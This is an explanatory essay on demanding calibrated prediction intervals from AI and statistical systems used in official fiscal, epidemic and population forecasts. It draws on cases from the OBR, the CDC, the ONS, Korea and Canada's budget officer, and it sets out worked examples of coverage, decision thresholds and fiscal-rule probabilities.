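# Requiring calibrated uncertainty from AI systems used in government forecasts

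## Official forecasts, the AI systems used in them, and what calibration means

An official forecast is one that a government body publishes or relies on to make decisions. Finance ministries set taxes and spending using forecasts of borrowing, hospitals plan beds and staff using forecasts of admissions, and actuaries value pension schemes using estimates of how many people will live to draw a pension. Every such forecast differs by some amount from the *outturn*, the figure that statisticians later record, and the gap can be larger than the sums ministers are arguing about. A *point forecast* is a single number with no statement of uncertainty, so it doesn't show how large the gap might be. A range with a probability attached does, provided the probability is right. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, their 90 per cent ranges contain the outturn nine times in ten.

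AI systems now produce some official forecasts and supply inputs to others. Anyone who has to write, meet or audit a rule for these systems needs to know what a government should require of a system before relying on it, and what it should keep requiring once outcomes are known. The answer depends a good deal on the type of forecast, because some outcomes are known within a week and others only after decades.

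### Budgets, epidemics and populations

In the United Kingdom the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), an independent body created in 2010, publishes the government's official economic and fiscal forecasts twice a year. The most recent, the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), appeared on 28 October and looks five years ahead, to 2031-32. The government has promised a surplus in 2029-30 on its current budget, which excludes investment, and the forecast determines whether the Budget's plans count as keeping that promise. It shows a surplus of £15 billion that year. Receipts and spending are each forecast to exceed £1.5 trillion by the end of the period, so an error of one per cent in either would wipe out the margin. Since 2010 the median gap between a three-year-ahead forecast and the outturn has been £34 billion. The OBR therefore puts the chance of the government meeting its target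 at 56 per cent, and estimates that a 70 per cent chance would require a surplus of around £50 billion.

The actual result for 2029-30 cannot be known before that financial year ends, about three and a half years after the forecast. When the OBR checked its forecasts for 2024-25, it looked at those from July 2020, March 2023 and March 2024.

Epidemic forecasts cover a much shorter period. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects flu forecasts through FluSight, a *forecast hub*, which is a shared platform where teams submit forecasts in one format so that the agency can score and combine them. For the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), 29 modelling groups contributed 37 forecasts, which the agency combined into a single forecast, called an *ensemble*. It covered the current week and the next two. Nationally, it gave a range of 4,100 to 24,000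 new admissions for the week ending 28 February, so the top was nearly six times the bottom. Actual counts arrive within days of a week's end. The count for the week to 7 February was available by the 12th, though it was provisional because fewer than 80 per cent of the country's hospitals had reported. A hospital manager can use a forecast like this to decide how many nurses to roster for the end of the month, and can check soon afterwards how accurate it was.

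Population projections are at the other extreme. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) normally publishes them every two years, and they extend 100 years ahead. In its April 2026 release, the ONS projects that the UK population will rise from 69.3 million in mid-2024 to 71.0 million in mid-2034 and peak at 72.5 million in 2054. It recommends the figures as a basis for fiscal projections, for planning health and education services and for estimating the future cost of state pensions. The Government Actuary's Department's *2024-based population projections* (2026) also mentions their use in pension valuations and in reviews of the National Insurance Fund, which pays the state pension. Statisticians estimate the population every year, about a year in arrears, so they can soon check the early part of a projection against these estimates, but the 2054 peak is 28 years away.

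Even then, the recorded outcome can be revised. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a London research institute, notes that statisticians have raised their estimate of net migration in 2022 by nearly 300,000 and cut their estimate for 2024 by 100,000. A forecast that matched the first figure may miss the revised one.

### Forecast, projection, scenario

The ONS tells users that its population projections "are not forecasts". A *projection* is a forecast conditional on stated assumptions, which here are mainly 1.42 children per woman, net migration of 230,000 a year, and death rates that fall by 1.1 per cent a year. If net migration is 400,000 a year instead, the resulting error is not evidence that the ONS calculated the projection incorrectly.

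The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, calls the line between projections and forecasts "a distinction without difference". Its argument leans on the etymology of the two words and is weak, because a failed assumption is different from a failed calculation. But the objection is stronger once somebody uses the numbers. The OBR explains in *Forecasting net migration* that the ONS projections used to be its main source for medium-term net migration, which accounts for about two thirds of the growth in the adult population in its March 2026 forecast. A budget that uses a projection this way depends on the assumption being right, whatever the label on the original table. According to the IFS, net migration between 2015 and 2025 averaged 170,000 a year more than the ONS had projected five years earlier. The OBR has since built its own migration model, partly because the ONS updates come too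 slowly for a series that fell from 891,000 in 2022 to 171,000 in 2025. It therefore seems right for a calibration rule to treat a projection as an official forecast from the moment a government body relies on it.

Budget forecasts are conditional too. The OBR's representatives told the UK Parliament that they have to take stated government policy as given, especially on public spending, while outside forecasters may guess that ministers will change course. A budget forecast can therefore miss because the economy developed unexpectedly or because the government changed its policy, and a fair audit has to separate the two causes.

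A *scenario* shows what would happen under stated assumptions, without attaching a probability to them. The OBR calculates that borrowing in 2027-28 could be £17 billion above its central forecast if energy prices peak higher and stay high for longer. The ONS publishes 13 variants alongside its principal projection. Its low assumption for long-term net migration is 105,000 a year and its high assumption is 455,000, and a separate variant sets net migration at zero. The ONS warns that the low and high variants are not lower and upper limits. They have no stated probability of containing the outturn, so nobody can judge whether they contain it too rarely. Demographers can attach probabilities to their projections. For example, the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) reports that ten years earlier the estimated probability of world population growth ending this century was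 around 30 per cent.

### How AI enters

The OECD's *AI in public financial management*, a survey of government uses, describes AI mostly as an assistant for small tasks or an adviser whose predictions support officials' own analysis. Finance ministries have been cautious. The models that forecast best tend to be black boxes, meaning that users can't see why an input led to an output, and the OECD reports that governments have leaned towards simpler systems for that reason. Forecasters also combine the older models with human judgement. The OBR feeds its committee's judgements into a large macroeconomic model and does not treat the model as the ultimate source of the forecast. An AI system therefore usually joins a process that already combines models and human judgement, and it can join in three ways.

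**Models trained on past data.** The most common arrangement is a machine-learning model that engineers fit to past data for one task, such as forecasting next quarter's GDP. Sweden's National Financial Management Authority (ESV) built a public web application that forecasts Swedish GDP and displays how much each input variable moved the result. According to the OECD, it outperforms Sweden's pre-pandemic official forecasts. According to the authority's own account, reprinted in Apolitical's *Forecasting GDP with Explainable AI*, staff had taken "first steps" towards using it in ordinary forecasting, and the main obstacle was who would be accountable if it went wrong. Neither account mentions a range around the forecast. The project aimed to make the model explainable, which is separate from calibration, since an official can know that interest rates pulled the forecast down without knowing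 how often such forecasts miss. ESV merged into the agency Statskontoret on 1 January 2026, according to Riksarkivet, the Swedish national archives.

Sweden's other forecasters have tested machine learning in research exercises. At the central bank, Den Reijer, Stockhammar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based forecasting in Sweden*, compared random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks with simple benchmarks for GDP and inflation, using 120 economic and financial series. *Forecasting quarterly GDP growth rates*, a working paper from the government's National Institute of Economic Research, tests a wide range of machine-learning models on the institute's own business and consumer survey. The OECD describes the central banks of New Zealand, France and Peru as exploring such models too.

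Korea has gone further and put its models into a working system. dBrain+, the government's financial management platform since January 2022, handles budgeting, payments and accounts. One of its modules monitors over 8,000 economic and social indicators and makes forecasts. *Shaping the Future of FMIS with Korea's dBrain⁺ Experience* (Nam, 2025), a presentation from the agency that runs the platform, lists a neural network for GDP growth, which uses a sequence of past values to predict a sequence of future ones, and an older statistical method for estimating the current quarter. Separate financial estimates come from an ensemble of three tree-based methods. Nam acknowledges that only a limited group of decision-makers uses the prediction models, "resulting in minimal impact".

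A sample screen from the Korean system plots minimum, median and maximum forecasts of daily treasury spending beside the actual figure, but gives no probability for the range. If spending falls outside the range once a month, an auditor cannot tell whether the model is failing or working as it should. If the range had a stated probability, forecasts made one business day ahead would provide enough results for a first check within a few months. PEMPAL's *The Future of IFMIS with Korean Experience* (2025), an earlier presentation for the same network of public finance officials, lists a need to "calibrate fiscal forecast models". This probably means retuning them to new data, the usual sense among modellers, and retuning does not guarantee calibrated probabilities.

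A feature listed on a slide is also weak evidence that a government relies on it. Both Korean presentations list AI-assisted tax revenue estimates, but in September 2025 Asia Business Daily quoted a researcher who described real-time revenue estimation as a research project with the finance ministry, begun the previous year amid errors of tens of trillions of won. The Korea Development Institute (KDI), which co-organised the forum where Korea presented this work, calls the model a "digital twin", roughly a simulation kept up to date with live data. PEMPAL (2025) includes Türkiye's machine-learning forecast of VAT revenue among its members' use cases. In France, the tax agency trained a system on four years of data to predict which municipalities would be in financial trouble in the fifth. A 2022 experiment covered 2,500 municipalities and flagged about 40 per cent of them, around 17 per cent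 of which the previous algorithm had not flagged. The OECD presents this as an improvement, and it may be, but its account doesn't give the number of newly flagged municipalities that did get into trouble.

**Forecasting code that an AI system writes.** A language model writes, tests and rewrites a forecasting program that people could in principle have written themselves. Google has built a system that works like this. The Google Science AI team also contributes one of the models in the CDC's flu ensemble, but the CDC's list names only the team and the model, so it is unclear whether an official US forecast already uses AI-written code. Government use of this method is best described as experimental.

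*Artificial intelligence and the economy* (Bank for International Settlements, 2024) contrasts language models with earlier machine-learning models, which each learned one task and needed someone to gather the data, write the code and train them. A language model can take on a new task from an instruction in ordinary words, with no new data or training, so an official could ask it for next year's corporation tax receipts. There seems to be no documented case of a finance ministry or central bank adopting the answer to such a question directly as an official forecast.

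That may not last. Korea's budget ministry has announced an "AI Budget Assistant", which an official expects staff to use to analyse up to ten years of fiscal data quickly (The Korea Times, 2026). According to Herald Business, the ministry plans to start four companion services before the end of 2026, for tasks such as monitoring bills and drafting report outlines, and to introduce the assistant later. None of these uses is forecasting. But staff who can ask an assistant about ten years of revenue can as easily ask it to predict next year's, and the answer could reach a briefing note without anyone having decided to adopt a forecasting model. A rule that covers only systems a ministry has registered as forecasting tools would miss this use.

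### What calibration means

A *prediction interval* is a range said to contain the outcome with a stated probability. The OBR's October forecast puts inflation at 3½ per cent in 2027, with a one-in-five chance of more than 4½ per cent and a similar chance of less than 2½. The range from 2½ to 4½ is therefore a 60 per cent prediction interval. *Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fell inside the intervals. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so well-calibrated 90 per cent intervals should have coverage of about 90 per cent.

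Suppose a ministry adopts a model that forecasts next year's tax revenue with a 90 per cent interval, and after ten years six of the ten intervals have contained the outturn. Coverage is 60 per cent. The model has claimed to be wrong one year in ten and has been wrong four. Could that be bad luck? If each interval really had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of six or fewer successes would be

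P(6 or fewer) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(10−k), summed over k = 0 to 6, ≈ 0.013,

or about one in eighty. Luck is a poor explanation, and the likelier one is that the intervals are too narrow. Had eight of the ten succeeded, there would be little to complain of, since a perfectly calibrated model does that badly or worse about a quarter of the time.

Assuming that forecast errors are independent overstates how much an auditor can learn from a record. A recession or a pandemic can spoil several forecasts in a row, so four misses in ten may reflect one surprise. Epidemic hubs have the same problem. Forecasts for fifty states over three weeks yield 150 intervals from a single round, but a wave that turns early does so in many states at once. A ten-year record of annual budget forecasts is short, a season of flu forecasts gives many results that largely repeat one another, and a century-long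 population projection has hardly any record of its own.

Calibration also applies to single probabilities. A little over half of the events that a forecaster rates at 56 per cent should happen. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one result, such as whether the government meets its target in 2029-30, cannot show that 56 per cent was the wrong figure.

Good coverage isn't enough, because a forecaster can achieve it with intervals too wide to be useful. An interval for next month's flu admissions that ran from zero to the population of the United States would always contain the true figure, but it wouldn't help anyone plan. A forecaster could even hit 90 per cent coverage exactly by issuing nine intervals like that for every one so narrow that it was almost certain to miss. So forecasters also care about *sharpness*, which is how narrow the intervals are, and they use scoring formulas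 that penalise both width and misses. Sharpness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated. The OBR's 60 per cent interval for borrowing in 2031-32 runs from a surplus of £38 billion to a deficit of £168 billion. A model that halved that £206 billion range would look far more useful to a chancellor, but it would be more dangerous if its coverage fell to 35 per cent.

The OBR builds its inflation and growth ranges from its past forecast errors. It assumes those errors are representative of future ones, though it cautions that future uncertainties are likely to differ from past ones. This is reasonable for an institution that has forecast in much the same way since 2010, but not if it adopts a new model and keeps the old ranges, which reflect the previous method's errors. A machine-learning model can generate a substitute record by forecasting past years from the data available at the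 time. This is harder with a language model because its training text may already contain the actual figures, so a clean record begins only when someone starts recording its forecasts before the figures are published.

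## How fiscal and epidemic forecasts have gone wrong

In March 2024, just before the financial year began, the OBR forecast that the UK government would borrow £87 billion in 2024-25. The government borrowed £152 billion. The March 2023 forecast had been £85 billion, so an extra year of information barely improved it. City AM's *OBR hands Rachel Reeves first damning pre-Budget report on UK economy* reports that the OBR's previous annual evaluation found it had underestimated borrowing by as much as 3.1 per cent of GDP. The two forecasts for 2024-25 were each too low by about 2 per cent of GDP.

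The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the gap to four causes: policies that ministers announced after the forecast, an economy that behaved differently from the forecast, items that statisticians moved into or out of the public sector, and a remainder that the OBR calls fiscal forecasting differences. It lists them separately for receipts and for spending. Netting one against the other gives the effect on borrowing, in billions of pounds, where a plus sign means that the government borrowed more than forecast:

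| Cause | March 2023 forecast | March 2024 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Policy announced later | +53 | +25 |
| Economy | −28 | −2 |
| Reclassification | +2 | +2 |
| Fiscal forecasting differences | +39 | +40 |
| Total | +66 | +65 |

In its summary, the OBR mostly blames the 2022 energy price shock and the government's response to it. Judging by the net figures, the shock seems to have raised borrowing through policy. Unexpected inflation raised debt interest and benefits, but it raised wages and tax receipts by more, so the economic surprises alone reduced borrowing. Ministers then increased departmental budgets that inflation had eroded. They also cut employees' National Insurance, at an estimated cost of £19 billion.

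The OBR has to assume that stated policy will continue, so it would be unfair to blame it for errors caused by policy changes. But an auditor who accepted policy changes as the whole explanation would have excused the remaining error of about £40 billion. Self-assessment income tax and small companies' corporation tax both fell short of the March 2024 forecast. The OBR also expected departments to leave more of their capital budgets unspent than they did, an error it had made for the previous year too. The split between policy changes and other errors is approximate, because the OBR uses a rule of thumb for some taxes and any mistake in the original costing of a policy ends up in the remainder.

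### Errors that cancel

In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, the OBR published three scenarios for the following five years. The central one put borrowing in 2024-25 at £116 billion, £36 billion below the outturn. This was closer than the forecast the OBR made almost four years later, just before that year began.

The OBR's scenario underestimated both spending and receipts in 2024-25, and the two errors largely offset each other. Spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher. The OBR had expected prices to rise by 7.7 per cent over the five years, but they rose by 23.8 per cent, which pushed up benefits and debt interest as well as income tax receipts. Ministers also increased spending by raising departmental budgets, and increased receipts by freezing tax thresholds.

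The errors in receipts and spending cancelled out partly because inflation tends to raise both, but this cannot be relied on. In the March 2024 forecast, receipts were within half a billion pounds of the outturn while spending was £64 billion too low, so the whole spending error passed into borrowing. Judged on borrowing alone, the 2020 scenario would look like the better forecast, but an official who used its spending figures to plan debt interest would have been badly misled.

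The scenarios also left out uncertainty about inflation. They differed in how quickly the economy recovered, and real GDP ended up inside the range they covered. But all three assumed the same path for inflation, and actual inflation left that path in 2021. Scenarios can therefore cover a wide range of outcomes for growth and still miss a forecast error in a variable they all treat the same way.

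### Tariffs and the US deficit

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, follows a similar rule to the OBR's. It assumes that current law will continue and ignores major administrative changes until the administration has taken a clear, official step. Its January 2025 projections therefore used the tariffs in force on the 17th, three days before Donald Trump, who had campaigned on raising them, returned to office.

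According to CBO (2026), customs duties brought in $195 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against a projected $76 billion. The deficit was $1,782 billion, $101 billion smaller than projected. Excluding customs duties, it was $13 billion *larger* than projected. That error is small only because the CBO underestimated both other revenues, by $89 billion, and spending, by $102 billion, and the two errors again mostly cancelled out.

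The January projection was a good estimate of the deficit under the tariffs in effect on 17 January, but as a forecast of US borrowing it left out a change that anyone following the election could have expected.

The case also matters for anyone who builds intervals from past errors. When the CBO measures its accuracy, it removes the estimated effect of laws passed after the projection but keeps the effect of unusual administrative action, because that is hard to separate. An interval based on this record would therefore allow for unexpected administrative action but not for new laws. The tariffs would have fitted well within it, since the June 2024 deficit projection was off by 0.7 per cent of GDP with tariffs included, and the CBO's average error over four decades for projections that far ahead is 1.1 per cent. A user can't tell from the numbers alone that the interval leaves out new laws,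 such as a tax cut.

### The productivity forecasts

The forecast errors described so far could each have gone the other way, but the UK's productivity forecasts have nearly always been too high. Productivity, or output per hour worked, largely determines how fast tax revenue can grow. It rose by an average of 2.2 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.5 per cent in the decade after, according to *Trend setters* (Thwaites and Christensen, 2025), a paper for the Resolution Foundation think tank.

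The OBR kept expecting productivity growth to recover towards its older rate. In March 2017 it forecast that trend growth would reach 1.8 per cent in 2021, although growth had averaged 0.2 per cent over the previous five years (Public Finance, *OBR budget revises down productivity growth forecast for UK*, 2017). It cut its final-year forecast by 0.6 percentage points that November and by another 0.1 in March 2020. In November 2025 it cut its forecast again, to 0.7 per cent in 2026, rising to 1.0 per cent in 2030 (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). The OBR concedes in *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* that successive forecasts were too optimistic.

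Thwaites and Christensen estimate that taking 0.2 percentage points off annual productivity growth would cost the government £14 billion in 2029-30, nearly as much as the £15 billion surplus that the OBR now forecasts for that year. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research argues in *The Missing Link* that the forecasting errors contributed to missed fiscal targets, and that most other forecasters were too optimistic as well.

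Why would competent forecasters repeat a mistake for fifteen years? Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026), in *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, a submission to Parliament's Treasury Committee by three specialists in forecasting, blame the way such models handle a lasting shift in the economy. They reduce the OBR's large model to a single equation with a long-run average, a random error and a coefficient ρ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much of this year's distance from the average persists into next year. Suppose the true average moves from μ to μ* and nobody updates the model. Once growth has settled at μ*, the model's forecast for h years ahead is

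μ + ρ^h × (μ* − μ),

and it misses the outturn by (1 − ρ^h) × (μ* − μ). The miss grows with the horizon until it equals the entire shift.

With the two averages above and an illustrative ρ of 0.8, a model that starts from growth of 0.5 per cent forecasts about 0.8 per cent for next year and 1.6 per cent for the fifth year. The forecast for next year looks tolerable, but the one for the fifth year, which fiscal rules tend to depend on, is off by more than a percentage point. When the forecasters rerun the model a year later with the latest data, its forecasts still move toward the same wrong average. A machine-learning model fitted mostly to data from before 2008 could well make the same error.

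The paper proposes a "smooth random walk", which estimates average growth from the previous two years. It compares this method with the OBR's forecasts using *data vintages*, meaning each series as it stood on the date of the forecast, so that the method could not benefit from later revisions. It measures accuracy by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared gap between forecast and outturn. On data up to early 2020, the simple method was substantially more accurate from about five quarters ahead. On data up to 2025, the two were similarly accurate up to about ten quarters ahead, beyond which the OBR's forecasts did increasingly worse.

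That is good evidence against the OBR's long-range productivity forecasts, but weaker evidence for adopting the alternative. The test covers one variable over a period in which the trend fell and stayed low, and a method that follows recent data does best in those conditions. If productivity growth returned to 2 per cent, the method would take a couple of years to catch up. The comparison also covers only point forecasts, so it doesn't show how wide an interval should be. The paper suggests that the OBR use the method to find out where its own model goes wrong, which seems the better use for it. If a new model can't beat a two-year average at five years ahead, a ministry has little reason to base a budget on it.

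The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) has since recommended an additional, longer forecast covering ten years, which would not count towards the fiscal rules. It rejects any fundamental change to the OBR's position. On the formula above, an outdated average does the most harm to forecasts that far ahead.

### When the record itself changes

Statisticians make large revisions to productivity figures as well as migration figures. *Navigating in the fog*, from the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), estimates that before the pandemic, figures for annual productivity growth typically changed by about 0.6 percentage points in the three years after the first estimate. For much of the past decade, the OBR assumed medium-term productivity growth of only about 1¼ per cent, so a typical revision is about half the size of the growth rate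 being forecast.

According to the 2024-25 evaluation, cash receipts matched the OBR's March 2024 forecast almost exactly, but receipts as a share of GDP were 2.1 percentage points lower than forecast. Much of the difference arose because the ONS had raised its estimates of the size of the economy, particularly for 2021 and 2022. For the same reason, public debt was 93.2 per cent of GDP, against a forecast of 98.8 per cent, even though it was £12 billion higher in cash than forecast.

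The same forecast of receipts was either excellent or poor, depending on the measure. A ministry that chooses the measure and the data vintage after seeing the results can usually find a combination that makes the forecast look good, so it needs to commit to both when it publishes the forecast.

### "Conditional on the absence of shocks"

Forecasters' reply to much of this is that a forecast error is not in itself a sign of bad work. The OBR describes its central forecast as "conditional on the absence of positive or negative shocks", and shocks do occur, so outturns will differ from the forecast.

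The reply is fair for some of the errors above. In July 2020, nobody could have predicted the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Gas prices in 2022-23 were five times what markets had expected at the time of the OBR's March 2021 forecast. Similarly, conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices this year a few days before the OBR published its March 2026 forecast, too late to include. By October, the resulting inflation and higher interest rates had pushed up the borrowing forecast, as the OBR's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026) explains.

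The reply is a much weaker defence of the forecasts of March 2023 and March 2024. By then the 2022 shock was at least a year old, and the OBR accepts that the question is how well it judged the aftermath. It had assumed that knock-on effects would add 25 per cent to the direct effect of energy prices on inflation, but later estimated that the figure was nearer 50 per cent. In March 2023 it forecast inflation of 0.9 per cent for 2024, while outside forecasters averaged 2.4 per cent. The outturn was 2.5 per cent. Energy prices were moving fast, so some of the gap between the forecasts may come from their being completed on different dates, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

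The OBR's defenders also point out that others do no better overall. A Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, cites an OBR review that found its accuracy comparable to that of outside forecasters and typically better than the Treasury's earlier record on GDP and borrowing. Lydia Prieg, chief economist of the New Economics Foundation, told the Treasury Committee that the OBR's record was respectable, certainly in the short term. This is evidence that forecasting is hard, but not that the errors were unavoidable, since forecasters who share a mistaken assumption will make the same error, as they did over productivity.

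The OBR also describes its central forecast inconsistently, as both the middle of the range of possible outcomes and the outcome if no shock occurs. These are the same only if shocks help the public finances as often as they hurt them. The pandemic and the energy crisis both raised borrowing. If most large shocks do, a no-shock forecast of borrowing will be below the true middle of the range, and a government that plans to meet its target by a small margin will be more likely to miss it than it thinks.

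More important for a calibration rule, the reply applies only to the point forecast. A prediction interval is meant largely to allow for shocks, and the OBR describes its analysis of risks as at least as important as the central forecast. A government can reasonably let a forecaster leave shocks out of the central number, but it should then expect the interval to account for them.

### Flu and COVID-19

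Epidemic forecasters' long records give a better idea of whether forecast intervals work, but their best-known failure, Google Flu Trends, gave no interval. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate, from counts of search terms, how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness, about two weeks before the CDC published its own surveillance figures. The system did very well in its backtest but missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and Google then revised it.

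Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Early in 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's figure. They argued that this was partly because Google kept changing its search service in ways that altered what people typed. A simple model that used only the CDC's two-week-old figures had a mean error of 0.31, against 0.49 for Google's system. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the search data did contain useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

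The problem was easy to see because, about two weeks after each estimate, the CDC published a figure to compare it with. A rule requiring an investigation after a long run of errors in the same direction would have triggered one within the first winter.

In the spring of 2020 the White House drew on COVID-19 forecasts from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which included uncertainty intervals. The first version fitted a bell-shaped curve to each state's daily deaths, so it projected that deaths would fall about as quickly as they had risen. In late March the institute forecast about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 38,000 to 162,000. On 8 April, after adding new data, it lowered the forecast to about 60,000 by 4 August, with a narrower interval of roughly 31,000 to 127,000. The country passed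 60,000 recorded deaths before the end of April. By 4 August it had recorded more than 150,000, which was just inside the March interval but well above the April one.

The daily forecasts did even worse. In *Learning as we go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) compared the institute's forecasts with the deaths that states reported. Next-day deaths fell outside the 95 per cent intervals as much as 70 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 5 per cent. Unforeseen changes in policy or the weather can't explain much of this error over a single day. The intervals greatly understated the uncertainty in the model's curve, and perhaps also in the daily counts, which depend on when states file their reports. Later versions had better coverage, mostly because the institute widened the intervals, so much that the researchers doubted the forecasts were of much use for planning.

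The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a fairer test than one model from the first weeks of a pandemic, since many teams contributed to it over a long period. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Most of the models beat a naive baseline, and ensembles did best. But when cases were climbing in the winter wave of 2020, the Delta wave and the Omicron wave, the share of 95 per cent intervals that contained the actual case count fell below 50 per cent.

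Average coverage can hide poor performance during surges. A model's 95 per cent intervals might contain the actual figure 95 per cent of the time in quiet weeks but only 45 per cent of the time when cases are surging. If surges make up a quarter of the record, overall coverage is 82.5 per cent, which looks like a modest shortfall. Yet in the surge weeks, when hospitals have to decide whether to cancel operations, the intervals miss the actual figure more than half the time. A standard that sets only an average would pass such a model if the quiet periods lasted long enough.

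### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Where it appeared | What a standard should require |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent bias | UK productivity; Google Flu Trends | A count of outturns above and below the central forecast, and a simple benchmark to beat |
| Unforeseen shock | Energy prices after the invasion of Ukraine | Intervals that allow for shocks, even if the central forecast leaves them out |
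| Changed policy | US tariffs in 2025; UK departmental budgets | A record of the policies assumed, and a statement of whether the interval allows for changes to them |
| Revised data | UK receipts as a share of GDP | A measure and a data vintage for scoring, both fixed in advance |
| Intervals too narrow | IHME death forecasts; US case forecasts during surges | Coverage reported separately for periods of rapid change |
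| Errors that cancel | The July 2020 scenario; the US deficit without customs duties | Scores for the components as well as the total |

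## Deciding what a forecast must state

Whoever writes a calibration requirement has to choose what forecasters will put a probability on, and that choice should depend on the decision the forecast serves. Besides a range around the forecast number, a hospital manager deciding whether to open a ward needs to know the chance that patients will outnumber beds, and a chancellor deciding whether to raise taxes needs to know the chance of missing a target.

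### Opening a ward

Suppose a hospital group has enough staffed beds for 180 flu admissions a week. Opening a reserve ward for a week costs £50,000. If more than 180 patients arrive while the ward is shut, the group has to cancel operations and transfer patients, which costs £400,000. The forecasting system's median for the week is 135 admissions, so a manager who saw only that figure would leave the ward shut.

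Write p for the probability of overflow, C for the cost of opening and L for the loss that opening avoids. Opening costs C whatever happens, and staying shut costs p × L on average. The manager should therefore open the ward when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Here C / L is 12.5 per cent. If the system gives a 20 per cent chance of overflow, keeping the extra beds closed costs £80,000 on average, so the manager should open them. The beds will be unnecessary four times out of five, and people who judge the decision by its outcome will call it a waste, but opening them is still cheaper on average.

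The saving depends on calibration. If overflow follows only one in ten of the forecasts that give it a 20 per cent chance, staying shut costs £40,000 on average, so the group loses an average of £10,000 each time it acts on the forecast. An overconfident system that gives 5 per cent when the true chance is 20 does more damage, because the manager saves £50,000 but takes on an expected loss of £80,000.

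Some decisions, such as how many nurses to roster, need a *quantile*, the level that the outcome has a stated probability of falling below. If u is the cost of being one nurse short and o the cost of having one too many, the best roster covers the u / (u + o) quantile of demand. A hospital that loses four times as much from a missing nurse as from an idle one should staff for the 80th percentile. Because these costs differ between hospitals, a national agency that publishes a probability for one threshold will help only a few of them, whereas a set of quantiles lets each hospital look up the one it needs.

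### Fiscal rules as pass or fail tests

The UK government has a target of a current budget surplus in 2029-30. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026) sets out that once 2029-30 becomes the third year of the forecast, the current budget must be in balance or surplus in the third year of every later forecast. A second target requires net debt to be falling as a share of the economy. The OBR judges whether the government is on course to meet both.

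Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) explain in *The OBR*, a Resolution Foundation paper, why such fiscal rules set targets for future years. Governments are tempted to tax too little or spend too much while in office, and a future target makes it politically damaging to abandon announced plans. How well the rule works is then limited by the quality of the forecast.

Take a government whose forecast surplus, its *headroom*, is 0.7 per cent of GDP, and suppose that past forecasts of the same kind have had errors with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of GDP. If the errors average zero and follow a bell curve, the chance of meeting the rule is

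Φ(0.7 / 3) = Φ(0.23) ≈ 0.59,

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its centre. So the government passes, with a 59 per cent chance of success. With headroom of 0.1 per cent it would pass at 51 per cent, and with a shortfall of 0.1 per cent it would fail at 49. The second government may have to raise taxes and the first may not, although their prospects are nearly identical.

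Curtice and colleagues compare the OBR to a football referee. They write that it is unfortunate when a match is so close that one decision settles it, and that the remedy is to play better. That is fair to the OBR, but a pass or fail rule gives ministers little reason to aim for more than a small margin. A rule could instead require a minimum probability of meeting the target. On these figures, a 70 per cent chance needs headroom of about 1.6 per cent of GDP, and a 90 per cent chance needs 3.8 per cent. More headroom means higher taxes or lower spending now to guard against errors that may never occur.

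A probability rule would also give governments a reason to prefer narrow intervals. If a new AI system reported a standard deviation of 1.5 per cent instead of 3, the same headroom would yield a 68 per cent chance instead of 59, so a government could improve its standing by adopting an overconfident model. If past forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5 per cent of GDP on average, correcting for that bias would lower the 59 per cent to 53.

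The choice of past errors also affects the probability a forecaster publishes. The OBR's October figures, a 56 per cent chance with a £15 billion surplus and a 70 per cent chance with £50 billion, both imply a standard deviation of a little under £100 billion if the errors follow a bell curve. Its median three-year-ahead error since 2010 was £34 billion, which on the same assumption would imply a standard deviation of only about £50 billion, and a 62 per cent chance with the £15 billion surplus. A few huge errors, such as the pandemic's, probably explain the difference, because they raise the standard deviation but barely change the median. A ministry should require forecasters to state which years' errors they used to calculate any probability they publish.

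### Canada's falling deficit

Canada's government has promised that its deficit will shrink as a share of GDP every year. The Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), who gives Parliament independent fiscal analysis, tested that promise in June 2026. In the PBO's central projection, the deficit would fall every year, from 2.2 per cent of GDP in 2025-26 to 2.1, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 and then 1.5 per cent in 2030-31. But the PBO put the chance that it would fall in all five years at less than 1 per cent.

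To get that figure, the PBO's analysts apply thousands of combinations of shocks from decades of Canadian history, including recessions, financial crises and oil price crashes, to the central projection. A rough calculation makes the result plausible. The projected falls are only one or two tenths of a percentage point a year, far smaller than an ordinary forecast error, so the chance of a fall in any given year is not much better than even. If the chance were exactly even and the years were independent, the probability of five falls in a row would be 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. The PBO's estimate is lower still, probably because many shocks fade, so an unusually good year tends to come before a worse one.

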